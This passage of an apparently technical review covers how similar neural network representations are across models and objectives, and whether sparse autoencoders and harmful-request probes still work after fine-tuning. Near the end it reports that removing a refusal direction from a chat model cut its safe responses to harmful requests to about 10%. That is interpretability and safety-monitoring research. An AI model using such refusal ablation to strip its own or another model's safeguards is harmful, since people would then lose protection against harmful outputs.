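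The weaker directions carried some signal, because adding them kept bringing each model's ordering closer to the ordering in its full representation. Adding them also left the agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, about the same. Each kind of model therefore seems to organise the details in a consistent way that the other kind doesn't share. The gains from longer captions stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

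Koepke and colleagues describe the result as shared coarse structure and separate fine structure, and compare the models to animals that live in different but overlapping *Umwelten*. The RSA figures suggest a slightly different account. Relative to the ceiling, agreement between models is about as high for images within one category as for the average positions of the categories. Agreement is lowest across all pairs of images, and with 1,000 equally common categories, about 99.9% of those pairs come from different categories. The models may therefore differ most in how they relate individual images to images from other categories, such as whether a dog on a sofa is closer to a cat on a sofa or to a wolf in the snow.

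This agreement within categories is compatible with the collapse on 15 million images, because two models can rank the photographs in a category in broadly similar orders and still choose almost entirely different sets of ten nearest neighbours from a very large collection.

### Untrained language models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a result that seems to undermine the evidence for convergence among language models. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA was 0.612 between pairs of trained models and 0.864 between pairs of untrained models with random weights. The neighbour score with k = 5 was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design,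 and that training makes them less similar.

Part of the difference in CKA could be due to chance, because the scores are uncalibrated. With 800 inputs and layers 2,000 activations wide, unrelated representations can have a CKA of up to about 0.71. This chance level is probably lower for the trained models, where a few directions often account for most of the variance. Gröger and colleagues saw the same inflation between unrelated random networks given the same inputs.

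Chance cannot explain the neighbour scores. Two unrelated models would score about 5/799, or 0.006, so the untrained models do arrange the problems similarly, probably because they respond to the words the problems share. An untrained model gives each token a random vector, and its attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens, spreads almost evenly over the text. The activation at the last token is therefore close to an average of the random vectors for all the tokens in the problem.

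Suppose each word has a random vector and a sentence is represented by the average of its words' vectors. Random vectors in a wide layer are nearly at right angles to each other, so "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", which share two of their three words, have a cosine similarity of about 2/3. "Dogs bark loudly" shares no words with either, so its similarity to both is about 0. This holds for any set of random vectors, so every untrained network of this kind would place the same sentences close together.

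Another of the study's baselines is consistent with this explanation. At the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before any attention, the CKA between trained models was 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies. But by chance alone, unrelated representations of 800 inputs should have an average CKA of at least 1/799, or about 0.001. We would expect a score of zero if every prompt ended with the same token, because the embedding at that position would never vary. All the similarity in later layers would then have to come from the earlier words.

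The average for trained models also combines very different values from early and late layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. The trained models had a CKA of 0.875 before that point, about the same as the untrained models, and 0.274 after it. Training therefore seems to make the late layers much less similar across models while leaving the similarity of the early layers about the same.

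Even where trained and untrained models have equal similarity scores, the untrained models could agree because they respond to shared words, and the trained models because they respond to shared meaning. If the trained models' similarity came from their design, they should also resemble untrained models. Usama and Chang did not test this, but in the image networks that Kornblith and colleagues studied, training produced most of the resemblance between early layers.

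The result is still a good reason not to treat a high raw score between two language models as evidence of what they have learned. It matters less for comparisons between vision and language. A photograph and its caption share no words or pixels, so two untrained models would have much less surface overlap to respond to.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those most of them got right (0.830). One might expect the opposite if models converge because they represent the world correctly. But the pattern reversed for mathematics, and raw CKA can differ between two sets of problems just because one set is more varied. Until a calibrated test confirms the finding, it is weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis.

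### What the models have in common

How similar two models are also depends on the input. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the representations of four differently trained vision models to fit each other as closely as possible, then measured how far apart the models still placed each image. Similarity between vision and language models was up to twice as high for images on which the vision models agreed as for images on which they disagreed.

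How much the models disagreed depended partly on the image. Disagreement calculated from three of the models predicted how far the fourth would deviate, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. The researchers have not yet identified why the models agree more on some images than on others.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn passages into vectors for tasks such as search, agree more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern was consistent with noise inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times as much noise. If so, models trained on more data should agree more, particularly about rare things.

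Bangachev and colleagues also propose an account of what the models share. Each object has a small number of attributes, and a model represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute:

representation ≈ sum of (weight × direction) over the object's attributes + noise.

An object's attributes don't depend on the model, but the directions and weights can differ between models. To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on many vision and language models and compared the latents. The latents of a vision model and a language model were often more similar than their original activations. This supports the idea that models share a list of attributes, although an SAE may also increase similarity by discarding weak directions on which the models disagree.

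The account explains how models can agree on neighbours but not on distances. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on grass, photograph A shows a brown dog on a sofa, and photograph B shows a white cat on grass. If every attribute has a weight of 1 and its own perpendicular direction, the first photograph has an inner product of 2 with A, because they share "dog" and "brown", and 1 with B, because they share "grass". If a model instead gives "dog" a weight of 1.5, the inner product with A rises to 1.5² + 1 = 3.25 and the one with B stays at 1, so A is still the nearest neighbour.

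Large differences in weight can change the neighbours too. A model trained to recognise terrain might give "grass" a weight of 3, which would raise the inner product with B to 9 and make B the nearest neighbour. Bangachev and colleagues therefore assume that the weights stay within a limited range in their proof that strong models have similar neighbourhoods. They expect the weights to depend on the training objective, which would make models with the same objective more alike. In this account, the list of attributes is task-independent, but the weight of each attribute is task-relative. This could also explain why CLIP became less similar to language models after training to classify images, since the new objective would have changed the weights.

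## How to test whether the training objective shaped the features

Publicly available models usually differ in several ways. If one model learned to match images with captions and another learned to classify photographs, they probably also had different training data, so a difference between their representations could come from the objective or the data. To isolate the effect of the objective, a researcher has to train networks that differ in nothing else. Several groups have done this, mostly with vision models, because those are trained on a wide range of objectives, while nearly all language models start by learning to predict text. The groups' results seem to conflict, largely because they measured different things.

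### The ideal experiment

The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose one dataset and one architecture.
2. Choose the objectives, such as reporting the shape or the colour of the same objects.
3. Train several networks on each objective from different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples.
4. Check that every network learned its task.
5. Compare every pair of networks at each layer, using the same inputs and the same score.

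The effect of the objective is then

effect = average similarity of pairs with the same objective − average similarity of pairs with different objectives.

Suppose pairs of networks with the same objective have an average CKA of 0.80 and pairs with different objectives average 0.75. If the same-objective pairs range from 0.60 to 0.95, the difference of 0.05 could easily be chance. The researcher can test this by randomly reassigning the objectives to the networks many times and recomputing the difference each time. The test requires enough seeds. With three networks per objective, there are only 10 ways to divide the six networks into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With five per objective, there are 126 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008.

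The fourth step matters because a network that failed to learn will look very different from one that succeeded. In Park's experiments with city locations, no network learned to judge whether two line segments cross when that was its only task. The resulting representations had a CKA near zero with all the others, which could have been mistaken for a large effect of the objective. Networks trained on the same single task also varied substantially between seeds, while networks trained on several tasks varied less.

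Untrained networks are a useful baseline for probes as well as for similarity scores. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) examines networks that classify events in a type of particle detector. A probe on an untrained network did much better than always guessing the most common class, and in all 16 settings this improvement was larger than the further gain from training the network. So finding a useful property in a trained network doesn't show that training put it there.

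### Why seeds can disagree

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) explain mathematically how networks can perform the same task with different representations. They study a linear network with two layers of weights. Its output is W₂W₁x, which stays the same if W₁ becomes QW₁ and W₂ becomes W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q. As in the linear autoencoder that Shi and colleagues studied, the second layer can undo any stretching by the first. The hidden layer can also contain almost any amount of information that the task does not need. To demonstrate this freedom, Braun and his coauthors took a network that sorts items into a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs correct.

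This freedom largely disappears if the network also has to tolerate small random changes to its weights. Suppose a signal passes through two weights whose product must be 1, such as 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. If each weight has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the product is off by about 0.14 in the first case and about 1.0 in the second. Tolerance to weight noise therefore favours balanced weights, which determine how strongly the hidden layer represents the signal. Braun and colleagues prove that neither tolerance to noisy inputs nor low error on new data has this effect. Their simulations of nonlinear networks followed the same principles.

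In one usage, a representation is "task-specific" if the training data determine all the similarities between inputs, and "task-agnostic" if these similarities depend on which of many equivalent solutions the network found. Task-agnostic representations in this sense are arbitrary, unlike task-independent representations, which follow the structure of the world. If networks trained on the same objective learn very different representations from different seeds, the objective may not determine the representation at all.

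### What training strengthens and suppresses

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen ran an experiment close to this design. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, each to report one of the three properties. They then fitted linear probes for all three properties to the networks' upper layers and compared the results with those from untrained networks.

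Colour was the easiest property to decode from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. Training made the property the network had to predict easier to decode, unless a probe could already decode it perfectly. Training also partly suppressed the other two properties.

Training even suppressed some properties that would have helped. In one version of the task, every shape had its own colour, so either property was enough to answer correctly. The networks mainly learned colour, and in two of AlexNet's layers a probe decoded shape less accurately than before training. When every shape had its own texture instead, the networks mainly learned shape. In both cases, they mainly learned the property that was easier to decode from an untrained network.

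In a separate experiment, networks received binary strings that contained a simple feature and a complex one. The complex feature predicted the right answer 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the simple feature even when it was right only 80% of the time. The features a network learns therefore depend on how easy they are to compute as well as how much they help with the objective.

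Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations using representational similarity analysis (RSA), with five runs per condition. Pairs of networks trained on shape had an average similarity of 0.62, about the same as pairs of untrained networks, while pairs trained on texture averaged only 0.41. Networks trained on different properties were less similar to each other than to an untrained network.

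The last result follows if training moves networks in different directions from a common starting point. Suppose that an untrained network represents shape, colour and texture equally strongly, as (s, c, t), and that training doubles the property the task requires and halves the other two. A shape network then has the representation (2s, 0.5c, 0.5t), and a colour network has (0.5s, 2c, 0.5t). Each has a CKA of 0.65 with the untrained network but only 0.13 with the other. Without noise, a probe could still recover all three properties perfectly from either trained network.

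### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

These experiments compared properties that a network needs with ones it doesn't. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) examines cases where a network needs several features equally. In the simplest experiment, a network received a list of binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy one was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly, but the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

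The researchers identified several causes:

- *Learning order.* The network learned the easy feature first, and the variance due to that feature kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- *The number of possible solutions.* A network can compute a complex feature through different intermediate steps, which spreads the relevant variance over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted variance due to any pattern in its four inputs, the gap vanished.
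- *Frequency.* Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%.
- *Position.* In transformers that output a sequence of answers, features reported earlier generally explained more variance near the output.

The bias towards easy features was common but not universal. When ResNets were trained to identify the shape, colour and texture of a single object, shape explained the most variance, although the networks learned colour faster. In simple networks trained with the Adam algorithm, dropout (randomly switching off some activations during training) could slightly reverse the bias.

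Steering confirmed that the network used both features. Moving the activations along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing the other answer. The hard feature needed a smaller push than the other, even though it was less prominent.

Methods that treat variance as a sign of importance can mislead. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four directions. Similarity scores can mislead in the same way. In later experiments described by Lampinen and colleagues, a network trained on an easy and a hard feature scored as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard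 feature. Some networks that computed the same hard features scored as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

One way to test whether the training objective shaped the features is to compare how prominent shape is in a network trained on shape and in a network trained on colour. This is safer than comparing shape with colour within one network, where colour could explain more variance either because the objective depends more on it or because it is easier to compute. The difficulty of computing shape is the same in both networks. It is also better to compare amounts of variance than shares. If the variance due to shape stays at 1 while the variance due to colour rises from 1 to 9, shape's share falls from 50% to 10%, even though its representation has not changed.

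### Where in the network the objective matters

The effect of the objective also depends on the layer. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on the same labelled photographs with nine losses and related penalties, then used CKA to compare 18 of the networks, two for each loss or penalty. The choice of loss made consistent differences only in the last third of the layers.

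Most of the alternative losses made the networks more accurate on the original task, by up to 0.9 percentage points, but made their last hidden layer less useful for other tasks. A linear classifier that used this layer to identify car models was 60% accurate with the standard loss, 37% with one alternative and 15% with another. The alternatives packed images of the same class more tightly together, as in neural collapse, which left less information about differences within each class. When the researchers trained all the layers further on the car task, every version reached about 91%.

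In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied what the networks had to predict. They used a 3D graphics engine to generate images of single objects against random backgrounds, then trained ResNets to estimate an object's distance, position, rotation, category or identity. In the early and middle layers, networks with different targets were often at least as similar as networks with the same target and different seeds. They diverged in the late layers, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

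Xie and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because all the networks were trained on the same varied images. To test this, they trained some networks on a spatial task with images of one object category and others on the same task with images of many. The networks trained on many categories represented category better in their middle layers, although the task did not require it. Similarly, varying the objects' positions improved the middle layers' representation of position in networks trained on other tasks. In networks trained to name categories, however, the same variation made the last two layers less sensitive to position.

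The choice of data in the ideal experiment affects how much the objective appears to shape the features. Networks with different objectives may learn much the same early features from varied images, but a researcher might find a larger effect of the objective with less varied ones.

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) show that changing only the labels can also reorganise a representation. They trained networks with the same architecture to sort the same photographs into between 2 and 64 broad classes, or into the usual 1,000. They used three seeds per condition and included an untrained network for comparison. To create the broad classes, they split another model's representation of the photographs in half along its main directions of variation.

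The network trained on four broad classes placed images from each class in separate regions, while the same four groups overlapped in the model that had supplied the classes. Mehta and Bonner tested whether networks trained on broad classes learn a simplified version of what the 1,000-class network learned. They kept only the strongest directions of each network and compared the result with brain recordings. The two kinds of network were still not equivalent, so the broad classes had produced a different arrangement.

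What the classes distinguished mattered more than how many there were. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes were at least as similar to activity in higher visual areas of human and macaque brains as the 1,000-class network was. When Mehta and Bonner instead defined the classes by raw pixel values, the networks were less similar to that activity than an untrained network was. Labels taken from another model may pass on some of what that model learned from its own objective, but labels based on handmade categories gave broadly similar results.

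### Do similarities on one dataset carry over to another?

Training many networks from scratch takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for effects of the objective in large collections of existing models. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) used 64 vision models and 23 image datasets to test whether the models most alike on one dataset are also the most alike on another.

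For each dataset, they computed the CKA of every pair of models, then correlated the scores from one dataset with those from another. Suppose that on photographs of everyday objects, models A and B have a CKA of 0.8, A and C have 0.5, and B and C have 0.4. On photographs of flowers, the scores are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. All the scores are lower, but the correlation is over 0.99 because the pairs keep almost the same relative positions.

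Across all pairs of datasets, the average correlation was 0.76. The correlations depended more on the models' training objectives than on their architecture or size. The results were most consistent for *self-supervised* models, which learn from images without labels or captions. They were least consistent for models trained on labels, particularly in comparisons with models trained on images and captions.

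The models trained on images and captions were the most similar to one another. Self-supervised models were less similar but more consistent, meaning that their relative positions changed less from one dataset to another. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, so the features behave unpredictably on images outside those categories. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the layer researchers usually take from a self-supervised model may be further from the output of its training task. The experiments on single layers suggest that such a layer would be less specific to the objective.

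The collection does not fully separate objectives from data. Only models trained on images and captions used the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, learned from labels. *MOSAIC* (2026) reports a similar pattern among models for microscope images of tissue, though their objectives and architectures also overlap somewhat. Models with the same objective were more similar in all six groups and on all seven scores, while models with the same architecture were not reliably more similar.

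### Which dimensions recur across models?

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from 162 vision models. They wanted to know which parts of a representation recur from model to model. Their method had four steps:

1. Compute how similar each model's last hidden layer makes every pair of 22,248 photographs.
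2. Break these similarities down into 50 dimensions per model. A dimension gives each photograph a weight of zero or more, so one dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red objects.
3. Match each dimension with a counterpart in every other model, and score the match by the squared cosine between their weights. If one dimension weights four photographs equally and its counterpart weights only two of those four, the score is 0.5.
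4. Average the scores over all the other models and correct for chance. The result is the dimension's *universality*.

The most universal dimension scored 0.54, whereas repeating the analysis on the same model gave a median of 0.84. Models therefore share some dimensions to a considerable extent, but none perfectly.

For the most universal dimensions, people who looked at the photographs with the highest weights could usually say what the photographs had in common, often a type of object. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. But the least universal dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure. The correlation between a dimension's universality and how much removing it worsened the explanation of the similarities was only 0.01.

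Interpreting a model by describing only the dimensions that people can recognise may leave out an equally large part of the representation. Some of the unclear dimensions could come from the method, since it cannot separate features that share directions in activation space.

Mahner and colleagues found no single factor that explained universality across the collection. Among 64 models trained to classify the same photographs, architecture had no significant effect. Neither model size nor accuracy predicted universality, and a larger labelled dataset made no significant difference.

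However, 25 encoders in the collection came close to the ideal experiment, because they had the same architecture and training images but each had learned a different visual task, such as removing noise, estimating depth or recognising objects. The researchers tested 23 of them, leaving out two whose tasks did not belong to any larger group. The type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, had the least universal. Every group's average was low, between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the whole collection.

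Two other comparisons of objectives found no significant difference, but they included only nine and ten models, too few to show that the objective makes no difference. In the smaller one, which compared training with and without captions, the estimated effect was fairly large, at 38% of the variation.

A universality score also depends on which other models are in the collection. At least 64 of the 162 had learned to classify objects, so a dimension useful for recognising objects had many potential matches. A dimension that tracked depth could reflect the world just as accurately and score lower because few of the other models' tasks required it. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours models built for tasks that people find useful.

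### Identical outputs, different internals

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still work very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also draw a picture of each neuron's activation at every pixel.

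One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an algorithm mutated and combined the networks that generated them. Over many generations, the visitors had produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted its network into an ordinary layered one. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls looked identical.

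In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. Changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without changing the rest of the skull. In the trained network, most neurons showed irregular patches, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and *entangled* because it mixes unrelated regularities.

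The trained network might contain the same tidy features along directions that do not line up with single neurons. To test this, the researchers looked at the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions. The difference between the networks remained.

The experiment shows that a network's outputs do not determine its internals, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The Picbreeder network had no fixed target, but it also came from a different search algorithm, an architecture that grew over time and a long series of human choices. Later work suggests that several of these differences matter. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients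 of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the pictures. This version produced a skull network that was much less fractured than the one trained with gradient descent, but had no neat features for the eyes or mouth.

### How the results fit together

An invented collection of networks shows how studies of the same models could disagree about whether the objective matters. Suppose that 100 networks have identical early layers. Half of them learned to report shape, and their last hidden layer is (2s, 0.5c, 0.5t). The other half learned to report colour, and theirs is (0.5s, 2c, 0.5t). Without noise, the results would be:

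| What the researcher measures | Result | Does the objective seem to matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for each property | 100% in every network | No |
| CKA between early layers | 1.00 for every pair | No |
| CKA between last hidden layers | 1.00 for the same objective, 0.13 for different ones | Yes |
| Each network's average CKA with the other 99, last hidden layer | 0.56 for every network | No |

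The second and third rows resolve most of the disagreement between Xie and colleagues and Hermann and Lampinen. Xie and colleagues found close matches between networks with different objectives, while Hermann and Lampinen found that such networks were less alike than a trained network and an untrained one. Hermann and Lampinen looked only at upper layers, where Xie and colleagues also found that networks diverged. The tasks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A network has to identify an object to work out how far it has turned, but it can report colour without any information about shape.

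The last row shows how Mahner and colleagues could find that no single factor accounts for universality even if objectives have a strong effect. Universality measures how many other models share a dimension, regardless of which ones. In the invented collection, every network has the same average, although its objective completely determines which networks it resembles. A better test for an effect of the objective would calculate universality twice, once among models with the same objective and once among models with different ones.

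Ciernik and colleagues measured something else, the consistency of similarities between models from one dataset to another. If a researcher tested the invented networks on images that didn't vary in texture, the CKA between last hidden layers would be 1.00 for networks with the same objective and 0.12 for networks with different objectives. These values are almost the same as on the other set of images, so consistency would be high even though networks with different objectives are very unlike each other. High consistency means that a researcher can rely on a comparison made with one dataset, whether it found the models similar or different.

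None of these measures shows what happens when a network's weights change, which is where the two skull networks differed most. That difference could matter whenever someone trains a network further. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks that produce identical pictures and finds that the well-organised networks better retain what they have learned when they learn something new.

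## Reusing a probe or dictionary after a model is fine-tuned

Developers usually train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further for each purpose, on different data and often with a different objective. *Instruction tuning* turns the base model into a chat model that follows requests, and *distillation* trains it to imitate text from a stronger model. Each resulting model is a *successor* of the base model. Ideally, a probe or an SAE built on the base model would work on every successor, because training a new one takes labelled examples or a lot of computation.

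A probe or dictionary should be easier to reuse after fine-tuning than between unrelated models. The fine-tuned model keeps the base model's layers and width, and its training starts from the base model's weights. Each dimension of a layer's activations therefore still corresponds to the same dimension in the base model, so researchers can apply the probe or dictionary without first mapping one model's activations to the other's. How well it works depends on how much fine-tuning changed the features.

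### Dictionaries usually carry over

To test whether an SAE suits a model, researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report

share of loss recovered = (loss with the layer set to zero − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the layer set to zero − normal loss).

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a middle layer of Mistral-7B in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. The chat model's normal loss was 1.70, and setting the layer to zero raised it to 10.37. With the base model's SAE, the loss was 1.80, so that SAE recovered 98.85% of the increase (8.57/8.67). The chat model's own SAE recovered 99.01%.

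These percentages make the two SAEs look closer than they are, because they are measured against setting a whole layer to zero, which does so much damage. The base SAE added 0.10 to the loss and the chat SAE added 0.08. The base SAE explained less of the variance in the chat model's activations (61% against 69%), even though it used more latents per token.

The comparison left out fewer than 1% of the activations, those with extremely large values, which mostly occur at line breaks and at the token that marks the start of a text. With these included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance. Further training on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations raised this to 65%, close to the 69% explained by an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

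Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE recovered only 25% of the chat model's loss. Instruction tuning had changed this model's weights by an unusually large amount. Transfer worked on the next generation, Gemma 2 2B. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base SAE added 0.86 to the base model's loss and 0.89 to the chat model's.

How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. SAEs trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned model as its own SAEs did, at every layer tested except the deepest. This fits the results from image networks, where the training objective had the most influence near the output.

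Dictionaries also still work after a model is changed without a new training objective. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half the weights in the main matrices of two language models to zero to reduce the resources needed to run them. On the compressed models, SAEs trained on the original models worked only slightly worse than SAEs trained after compression.

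### The same latents, active on different inputs

A base SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still give a misleading picture of them. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, gave the first hint of this. On replies written by the 9-billion-parameter chat model, base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model did, but the gap was larger for unexplained variance. The paper suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight of old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next word.

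*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) examined the reuse of base-model SAEs in six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat conversations, while keeping the SAE on the base model, increased unexplained variance by about 5%. Moving the SAE to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so most of the apparent effect of fine-tuning came from the change of text. For the Qwen models, unexplained variance hardly increased, which the paper attributes to the conversations in Qwen's original training data.

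One might explain the good reconstruction by saying that the activations barely change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does report that activation vectors remain highly similar even after substantial fine-tuning. But Galichin and colleagues found that for 13–17% of tokens, the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. They then compared which latents were active in the two models on those tokens:

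overlap = number of latents active in both / number active in either.

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Since about 100 latents are active at a time, the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. Yet the SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation was closer to that activation than the base model's activation was, so the dictionary still described these tokens. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*, meaning that the directions remain useful but become active on different inputs.

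Researchers listed the 64 latents whose activation rose most on harmful requests in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Only five latents were on both lists. They then built an approximate refusal direction from each list and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the direction built from the chat model's list cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's list cut it only to about 70%. Someone who had labelled the latents on the base model would have missed most of those that control refusal in the chat model.

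A chat model's own dictionary also captures refusal somewhat better than the base model's. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the refusal direction reconstructed with the chat model's SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, compared with 0.86 for the base model's SAE.

### Moving a probe for harmful requests

The most direct test of probe reuse is Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). He trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned model, and a reasoning model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 using 800,000 examples prepared with it.

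His main test set was XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", contain alarming words, and the unsafe ones use the same words to ask for something harmful. He always tested a probe on types of prompt he had left out of its training.

He measured performance by *AUC*. If you pick one unsafe and one safe prompt at random, the AUC is the chance that the probe gives the unsafe one the higher score. Suppose two unsafe prompts score 3 and 1, and two safe prompts score 2 and 0. The unsafe prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

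Tsatsos also measured how far the *safety direction* had rotated in each successor. This direction runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base model | Distilled: change in AUC | Distilled: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC | Instruction-tuned: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
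| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the size of the rotation did not predict how much their performance changed. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. The tests cannot exclude small losses. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the confidence interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals for XSTest are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

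Distillation also rotated 38 other directions about as much as the safety direction. These were built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", so the rotation was not specific to safety.

### Why a rotated direction can still be read

Random directions in a wide layer are nearly 90° apart, so a direction that has rotated by 35° is still much closer to the original than a random one would be. A short calculation shows how much accuracy a probe should lose for a given rotation.

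Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of points with the same spread σ in every direction, and that their centres are dσ apart, where d is the *class separation*. A linear probe measures only each point's position along the probe's direction. If that direction runs from one centre to the other, the probe measures the full distance between them, dσ. If fine-tuning rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ, the old probe measures a distance of only dσ cos θ. The spread along the probe's direction is still σ because the clouds are round, so the separation falls from d to d cos θ.

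To convert separation into AUC, take the difference between the scores of one unsafe and one safe prompt. It has a mean of dσ and a standard deviation of √2σ, so if the scores follow a normal distribution,

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A probe trained on the distilled Llama model itself had an AUC of 0.930, which means d = 2.09. Multiplying by cos 35° = 0.82 gives 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886. Even a probe that loses everything the rotation predicts would thus lose only about 0.04. The transferred probe scored 0.897.

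In all four distilled models, the base probe kept more of the separation (88% to 98%) than the angle predicted (cos θ of 0.82 to 0.86). Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lay in directions the probe does not use. This would help the base probe if the new directions are noisy, but not if the clouds are perfectly round, because a new probe could then make full use of those directions and outperform the old one.

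For example, suppose the class centres in a base model differ by 2 along the first activation only. In the fine-tuned model they differ by 2 along the first activation and by 1.2 along the second, so the direction between them has rotated by 31°. Each class has a spread of 1 along the first activation and 3 along the second. The old probe reads only the first activation, so its separation is still 2. The best new probe would reach √(2² + (1.2/3)²) = 2.04. The old probe keeps 98% of that separation, although the cosine similarity between the old and new directions is only 0.86.

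The extra separation may also be partly an artefact, because each successor's own probe was trained on only about 400 prompts and was probably worse than the best possible probe. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory, and it did not appear consistently in the instruction-tuned models.

### What the AUC leaves out

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, but a filter that blocks everything above zero might then block every prompt. Similarly, the probes' ranking carried over to the distilled models better than their default threshold did. At that threshold on OR-Bench, the probes flagged 29–42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful when applied to the base models, and 38–68% when applied to the distilled models.

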